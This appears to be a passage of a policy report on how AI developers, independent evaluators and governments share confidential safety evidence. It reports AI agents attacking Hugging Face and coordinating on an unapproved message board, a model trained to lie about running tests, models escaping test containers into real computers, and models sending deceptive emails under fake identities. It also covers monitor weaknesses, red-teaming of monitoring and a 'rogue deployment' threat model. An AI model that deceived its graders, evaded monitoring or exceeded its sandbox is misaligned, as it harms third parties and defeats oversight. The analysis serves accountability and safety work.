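Hugging Face could investigate the damage to its own systems, but OpenAI had most of the evidence about the agents' motive. That motive matters to other developers because it affects what they should fix. If the goal is to get the answers, a developer can guard them better. If the goal is to understand the scoring, the agents look more like the reward-seeking models that Apollo and OpenAI had studied, and any developer that trains with graders could have the same problem.

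The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An evaluator who had received only a folder of transcripts by email might have believed the spoofed ones were real.

Even at one message every ten seconds, three people working eight-hour days could have read only about 52,000 of the messages in six days, so they would have needed software to sort them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators acknowledges that the team published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code. The report marks any redactions by OpenAI that mattered to the conclusions. It probably helped that the incident was already public and that the agents' messages revealed little about how to train a better model.

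### One evaluator, four competitors

METR compared rival developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and private information such as how they used the models inside the company. Any of the four would be very unlikely to share this with the other three.

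METR examined whether agents working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. Its main conclusion, given in its *Progress Report* (2026), is that these agents may well have been both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents keep working without the company's knowledge. This finding is more useful than four separate announcements would be, because one organisation asked all four companies about the same danger.

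METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could go into the public report, but had no editorial control over that report. Each company therefore received feedback on its own models without sharing it with competitors.

This headline conclusion describes the four companies as a group, though, so a customer or regulator can't use it to tell which one has the worst problem. Reporting on them as a group may have helped persuade the rivals to take part, but it puts less pressure on the weakest company than a ranking would.

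### The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside models). The table sets out the main terms. The OpenAI column uses the publication terms that Apollo announced, and the other three organisations' terms may differ.

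| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Six for Apollo's assessment, plus the other three organisations |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | A first phase, lasting four months for Apollo |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | What each assessment needs, such as training checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
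| Subject | METR's risk assessments of Anthropic | A particular subject for each assessor |
| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
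| Explaining redactions | METR can disclose that they happened and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects readers from office rumours, but conversations are also how investigators learn of problems that nobody wrote down.

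Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI instead described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises developers made to the government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz sees this as an apparent retreat but hopes the first phase leads to something stronger.

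The criticism seems fair. Limiting assessors to the information each evaluation needs hampers an investigation, just as need-to-know rules do inside a company. An evaluator who has agreed to study a single training run may have to ask for a new agreement before following an unexpected clue into another team's records, while one with employee-like access can follow it under the existing terms.

But the access OpenAI gives may go deeper within its limits. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR can sample checkpoints and training transcripts, set its own priorities and run its own experiments, which is close to what Apollo wants from a review of training.

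Goodfire is less clearly an evaluator. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which may well make the models safer but gives the public little independent evidence.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that trade secrets would leak through the published findings or through evaluators who might later work for a rival.

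Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, explained that the dispute is hard to settle because crucial intellectual property, as a developer sees it, can overlap with the evidence an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. One example is a training method that makes a model both better and less honest.

Anthropic announced its arrangement two days after the Reuters report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. This improved on earlier terms. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation in September, METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, though METR approved the final text. Before the new arrangement, METR had also agreed to review Anthropic's August risk report on terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication.

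Anthropic did not use that veto, and redacted nothing from the review. It redacted far more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. This is probably because METR had seen more. The earlier review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the later assessment followed eleven weeks of access to researchers, training metrics and unreleased models' scores. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because a company may have few redactions only because it showed the evaluator very little.

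### What redaction hides

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers read the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Because of those examples, they rated Anthropic's monitoring as weaker than the public evidence suggested.

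The evaluators' best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited ability stops being reassuring as models improve, whereas a reader who trusted the monitoring would expect the risk to stay low for longer.

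Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a description of what a monitor misses can help someone evade it. But the omission made the company look better. METR partly corrected this in its review by telling readers that the withheld evidence was unfavorable.

The November assessment shows a subtler problem. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private report was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it made the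 speedup sound more clearly below two than the private report did.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The benchmark analysis that METR could publish gave about 1.9 in its main version and between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well. That range runs from almost no change to making a year's progress at the earlier pace in about four months. METR had other evidence to help it choose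 among these estimates, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason if a closer race makes everyone less careful. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

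### Verdicts or evidence

Apollo suggests that an evaluator could report only a conclusion, but Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can and let other scientists reach their own view. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might escape human control, so there is little for an evaluator to simply verify.

Part of Cotra's reasoning is that developers learn about one another's safety work mainly from public reports, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' reports for help with problems such as monitoring, but the reports rarely contain enough detail to copy the methods. Being told only that a rival's monitoring is adequate would help them even less. Publishing evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluator, which makes it harder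 for a company to pick a friendly one.

The better approach probably depends on the question. A trusted evaluator can answer factual questions in a sentence, such as whether graders saw a model's reasoning or whether more than a billion tokens were involved. But competent people will disagree about whether monitoring is good enough, and one evaluator's verdict can't settle that. Most of the important questions in 2026 are judgments like this, so Cotra has the stronger case, even though her approach requires developers to give up more.

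### Leaks between rivals

METR and Apollo are valuable partly because they work with more than one developer, but developers worry about them for the same reason. An evaluator who has seen how one company fixed a training fault will find it hard to forget the fix when the same fault turns up at another company. Telling the second company about the fix would improve safety but reveal the first company's confidential information.

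According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer could discourage theft, but could also discourage employees from telling evaluators about problems. Exclusive teams would protect secrets better, but with six people per team, six developers would need 36 evaluators with rare skills, and nobody on those teams would see evidence from two companies at the same time.

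METR already sorts its information by sensitivity. The strictest category covers model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. The next covers private models' outputs and hidden reasoning. METR limits access to both categories within the organization. It could assign a separate team to each company and let a few people compare the teams' findings, but those people would then know the most valuable secrets.

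Technology may help with narrower questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets, such as private test questions, and discuss cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both sides. In principle, a sealed computer could run the evaluator's questions on the developer's model and release only the score. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine safeguards for remote evaluations that cover a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

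This works well for a fixed test with a known answer. It would have helped much less in the Hugging Face investigation, where the investigators had to read the evidence to find out what to ask.

### A new target for thieves

Someone who can't steal confidential information from a developer may try to steal it from the developer's evaluator instead. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year and believes that neither exposed sensitive information.

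In March, a METR researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an app written with AI silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, then used the key for three weeks to run public models. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the models' developer had given METR free credits, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft. METR was also used to experiments that consume many tokens and produce strange errors, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

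The May incident came closer to exposing secrets. Attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. At the time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have let someone read unpublished data. METR had meant to keep sensitive data out of the viewer's database, but some data from private models had got in. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

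METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications to a separate system, added spending alerts and expanded its monitoring. These changes are sensible, but they show how basic some of the weaknesses were. METR was not unusually careless, since Anthropic's accidental leaks that spring were comparably basic. But METR is a small non-profit that holds several developers' secrets, and it has fewer people than Anthropic to protect them.

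Embedding evaluators at the developer reduces this risk. METR's staff at Anthropic work in the company's offices on its equipment, which means much of the evidence never needs to leave the company.

Having outside evaluators work on the developer's systems could also prevent accidents during tests. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computers in three incidents, which Anthropic traced to a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. Evaluators often test models without safeguards, which makes a badly isolated test more dangerous than ordinary use. But the Hugging Face attack came from a test at OpenAI itself, so moving tests in-house would not prevent every accident.

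### Depending on the developer's goodwill

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to decline the work if it were subject to the rules for accountants.

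Others have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long been concerned with catastrophic risks from AI (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Such ties could as easily make an evaluator too alarmed as too lenient, so critics on both sides can find the ties suspicious.

For METR, at least, access is a bigger problem than money. METR runs on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It did the Hugging Face investigation and the Mythos 5.1 evaluation without pay. But it relies on AI companies for the model access and free usage that much of its research needs, and Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment.

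METR's published work is some evidence that it doesn't go easy on the companies it evaluates. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and also published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another three attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Both gave METR more access afterwards, so criticism evidently doesn't always end the relationship.

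None of this answers Gyges' point about authority. METR can embarrass a developer, but it can't make one delay a model or hand over a document. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't dismiss them.

Some of the experts Reuters spoke to warned that, without agreed standards and legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine them. A conflict-of-interest policy or a ban on owning shares reduces the evaluator's incentive to favor the developer, but only a legal right of access would prevent the developer from ending an inconvenient inquiry. Anthropic has set a 15 December target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would pay them and what they could see.

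## Governments as recipients and brokers of confidential safety information

Governments can require every developer to hand over safety evidence that an outside evaluator can only request. They can also learn of a fault in confidence and tell the developer's rivals only what they need to know. California and the European Union already collect confidential reports on frontier models, and New York will start in January 2027. But their reporting rules set out no way to warn other developers, so governments currently do little to spread the safety information they receive.

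### What a public recipient changes

A developer that admits a fault can lose customers to rivals that have the same fault and stay silent. If the law requires all developers to report such faults, none gains by staying silent, and reporting one no longer makes a single company look careless. Antitrust risk is also lower, because companies that each obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another.

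Filing in confidence also cuts the commercial cost. In the earlier example, a developer gave up a $60 million lead by sharing a finding with a rival, for a net loss of $20 million. If it tells only a government office, it loses the lead only if the office leaks. A developer that cares only about profit will file a report if

$$u \times F > k \times L$$

where *u* is the probability that officials discover a missing report, *F* is the fine, *k* is the probability of a leak and *L* is the lead. With a 1% chance of a leak, filing costs $600,000 on average. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). That would be enough if officials caught more than 60% of missing reports. It would make almost no difference to a decision about telling the rival directly, which still costs $20 million.

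Officials probably catch far fewer than 60%, because often only the developer's own staff know that anything went wrong, which makes whistleblowers very important. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside audits from their own law, the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

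### What California, New York and the EU require

SB 53's duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that much of the RAISE Act's wording matches SB 53 and that the Trump administration would prefer a single federal law over separate state laws.

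The EU's code of practice is one voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding rules on general-purpose models. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The Act's rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

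The table compares the duties of the largest developers. In the two states, these are companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: safety chapter of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to reduce risk |
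| Confidential filings | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | The same | A full report on each model, including how the developer trained it |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Trade-secret redactions | Allowed in public documents, with a reason | The same | Allowed in public summaries but not in the report to officials |
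| Where officials may send incident reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies | No set route to other developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |

The two state laws differ mainly in how soon a developer must report an incident. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, which may be well before it knows the cause. But the deadline seems manageable, because the report needs only the same four items as California's and the developer can amend it later.

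EU officials see much more. The code, as published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, commits developers to giving a high-level description of a model's architecture, training method and data, and to explaining how testers elicited its abilities. Developers must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and outline the techniques they plan to use over the next six months. They send this report to the Commission's AI Office and may redact it only where national security law requires.

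The deadlines for EU incident reports depend on the harm. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports cover the chain of events and the root cause.

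These differences affect what officials could learn from the developer whose new grader taught its model to lie about running tests. If the fault qualified as an incident in California, officials there would learn little more than that it had happened, while EU officials could learn why. If another developer's model report described a similar grader, EU officials could also see that this second company was probably running the same risk.

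### Who hears about a report

California receives incident reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a confidential portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). State law exempts the reports from public-records requests. Officials can share them with other parts of government but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's officials have more discretion over whether to weigh those risks.

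Other developers will have to rely mainly on annual summaries. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, according to Counsel Stack. New York's first summary is due in 2028. If a developer reported a training fault in February 2027, its rivals might not hear of it from New York for eleven months, and they could have trained several more models by then. The summary might also be too vague to use, because officials must leave out anything that would reveal a trade secret.

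The EU code depends on developers getting warnings faster than it provides them. If a near miss involving "a similar model" undermines a developer's case that the risk is acceptable, the code can require the developer to update its model report. But the developer would usually have to learn about a rival's near miss from the press, a research paper or the rival itself.

Governments could fix much of this by requiring each incident report to include a second, shorter statement for other developers. It would give the symptom and the general cause, and officials would forward it without the company's name. Rivals might still guess the source, but they would get the warning within days and learn little about the company's training method.

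### Incidents that slip through the definitions

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. SB 53 may not have required either company to report this. The law requires developers to report theft of weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

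OpenAI's agents might have met that last test, since they coordinated on an unapproved message board. Anthropic's case seems less likely to meet it, because one of its models wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, which is a dangerous mistake but not an attempt to deceive Anthropic. The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so it would leave the same gap. In the EU, a break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, though it is less clear how the code treats a model not yet on the market.

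Another gap is that both state laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that reached the frontier with less compute would have no duty to report on that model, though California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

### Casar's letters and the California lawsuit

Because Anthropic had no clear duty to report, Congress had to request information. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company about three of the break-ins and asked for the logs. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called its reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs or said how often its internally deployed models had left their authorised containers over the past year. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and Casar asked which models and dates these covered and whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents.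 By the end of September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Anthropic could have had good reasons to keep the logs private. The logs might show attackers how to break into a system, or reveal test questions and raw reasoning that a rival could copy. But Casar had a point that nobody outside the company could check Anthropic's assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic had agreed to let METR investigate. That gives an independent group some of the evidence, but Congress gets only what METR can publish.

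A government body that receives information in confidence would suit this dispute better than a letter, which Anthropic could lawfully decline to answer, but it would need the power to demand evidence. SB 53's incident provisions give California's officials a short report to review but no express right to the logs behind it. The European Commission, by contrast, can request information and access to models.

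The letter also contains some of the best evidence that early warnings would help. The first of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so the disclosure probably prompted the search. A team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication by the company's agents in late May, but nobody escalated it. If OpenAI had recognised the danger and warned its rivals then, Anthropic might have started looking about eight weeks earlier, before another of its incidents occurred in June.

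OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August that acknowledged this missed warning. On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). An admission that staff saw early signs is useful to anyone trying to prove foreseeability, whether or not California relies on it. Other developers' lawyers will notice that California sued OpenAI after it published far more than Anthropic gave Casar.

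Confidential filing would not remove developers' fear that their reports will be used against them. California's SB 53 withholds incident reports from journalists and competitors, but the state attorney general, who enforces the law, can see them. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that this will hold in practice.

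A state could bar prosecutors from using a company's prompt, honest report of an unintended failure as evidence against it, but still let them bring a case using evidence they found elsewhere. American pilots receive similar protection when they report mistakes. The state would lose some cases, but probably fewer than it seems, because without protection many of the reports would contain very little information.

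### Testing by governments

Testing lets officials find faults that a developer has missed or left out of its reports. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI also relies on voluntary access. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given both bodies versions of its systems with and without safeguards, along with its safety classifiers' scores. The testers found weaknesses that led Anthropic to redesign part of its defences.

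Government AI safety institutes can get confidential access to developers' models partly because they don't sell models themselves. But the confidentiality that persuades a developer to take part can also stop testers from warning other developers about the flaws they find. A tester who finds a jailbreak in one company's model could try it on another's without revealing where it came from. This would check the second model for the same flaw while protecting both companies' secrets.

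The American government set up a further review in August 2026. Officials presented it to the leading developers at the White House but did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms from sources and other reports:

- Developers can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch as possible.
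- The review covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review in high-security environments that log access in detail.
- The company's own employees have limited access to the model during the review.

The last term could reduce the risk from using an unreleased model inside the company, but it could interrupt the developer's safety work. Officials who review a nearly finished model also learn little about how training produced a fault. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials are allowed to warn other developers about what they find.

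AISI has been more open about some of its results. It reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. By publishing these results, AISI showed every developer what to look for. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking the two models.

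AISI had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so its own tests caused the harm. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. Government testers evidently need the same containment measures as the companies they examine.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

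The accord creates no legal duties but leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

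The auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and a company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The standards due in January are internal, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards.

Under the reported terms, auditors give their findings to the company's own board. The terms don't cover sharing those findings with the government or exchanging incident reports between companies. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to share warnings. The meetings would include SpaceX, which isn't in the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon and Microsoft, Forum members that didn't sign.

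Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who distrusts the companies' requests for an antitrust exemption, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates. His involvement may reassure them that federal enforcers won't object to the meetings, but it wouldn't protect the companies from a private lawsuit like the one their subscribers filed in September.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposed turning many of these voluntary steps into federal law. The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities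 may eventually work better.

The proposal would also close one of the gaps in SB 53 by making any theft of weights reportable, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, as in California. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic doesn't suggest a percentage, but 1% of its projected 2026 revenue of $26 billion would be $260 million, a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

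Anthropic also sets a demanding standard for redactions: a reader of the public risk report should be able to judge the level of risk similarly to someone who has seen everything. Its July assessment only partly met this standard, because the examples it withheld led METR to rate Anthropic's monitoring lower.

The proposal would give developers channels for reporting distillation to the government "and to other Covered Developers", and legal protection for sharing jailbreaks, defensive research and threat intelligence with one another. Reports of critical safety incidents would go to federal agencies and national laboratories. Anthropic doesn't propose a channel for passing lessons from those incidents to other developers, although the legal protection might cover a company that chose to share them. As in the Forum's exchange, rivals would find it easiest to cooperate against outsiders who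 threaten their profits.

An agency could pursue fines or a ban on further releases if a developer failed to publish its reports or an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic suggests several limits on this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would make the agency depend heavily on the evaluators, and therefore on who chooses them.

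### Licensed private bodies as go-betweens

A government may struggle to hire people who understand frontier training, because developers can pay them far more. To address this, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which.

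A licensed body could make a good broker. If it oversaw three developers and discovered the grading fault at one of them, it could inspect the graders at the other two without explaining why, and tell each company only whether its own graders had a problem. Nobody would have to write a warning that rivals could trace to the first developer, and that developer's training method would stay secret. The body's staff would know all three companies' secrets, so the body would need security as strong as the companies' own.

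However, developers may choose the most lenient regulator, and a strict one could lose customers. Anthropic's framework addresses the same problem with independent evaluators, which it calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests the government could license evaluators, rate their rigour and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. Random assignment looks like the most useful of these measures, because evaluators can't win business by being lenient if developers don't choose them.

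Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body modeled on FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. An AI body without similar supervision would be closer to an industry club, even if it hired excellent staff.

### Capture, leaks and rules that favour large firms

Officials presented the August framework to only a handful of companies, according to a source who spoke to Nolan. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the review, which spares their developers a delay but may also deny them the approval. The review would also miss the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

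The delay could matter commercially, because a 30-day wait would use up roughly a sixth of the lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones on cyber tasks in October. A company with a large lead can absorb the delay more easily than one that is barely ahead, so even a voluntary review may suit the leaders best.

The state laws do more to protect small firms. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also makes the large developers fund the office that supervises them, dividing the cost proportionally. That spares taxpayers, but an office funded by a few companies may hesitate to upset them. The risk is smaller than for an evaluator that relies on voluntary payments, because the companies can't lawfully stop paying.

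Officials can also misuse confidential information, and developers have had reason to fear this since the June dispute over Fable 5. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public can see and question its work. A civilian agency could probably explain its decisions more easily than the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the August framework covers.

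Leaks are a more familiar danger. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people. An archive of EU model reports would be smaller but very attractive to thieves, since it would describe several developers' training methods and plans in one place. California's four-item incident reports would be much less useful to thieves, but also to officials trying to work out which other companies have the same fault.

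Inspectors with security clearances could review the fuller evidence while leaving most of it on the developer's computers. Officials would then store only their conclusions and the warnings they sent to others. A government can still publish its rules, including which models it reviews, what it tests and when it will warn other companies, while keeping each company's filings confidential.

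## Agreements to slow development and how rivals could verify them

An agreement to slow development requires each company to give up work that might put it ahead and to trust that its rivals are doing the same in buildings it can't enter. This demands much more of companies than having a government pass one developer's warning to the others, which doesn't require anyone to hold back a product. By December 2026, the heads of several frontier developers had backed slower progress in principle, but they had not settled what to limit or who would check.

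### The proposals of 2026

In June, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house research group, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The sceptical blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the passage. The idea depended on others joining in. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic planned to work with governments, researchers and rivals over the following months to find out whether a coordinated slowdown was feasible.

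In July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, because no such tools existed. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Pachocki of OpenAI, Kaplan and Amodei of Anthropic, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Another signatory, Dean Ball, said that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On that reading, progress could still speed up, but by less than expected.

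Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a three-step plan in September:

1. Each company gives embedded evaluators lasting access, so that someone outside can check its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments seek limits with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

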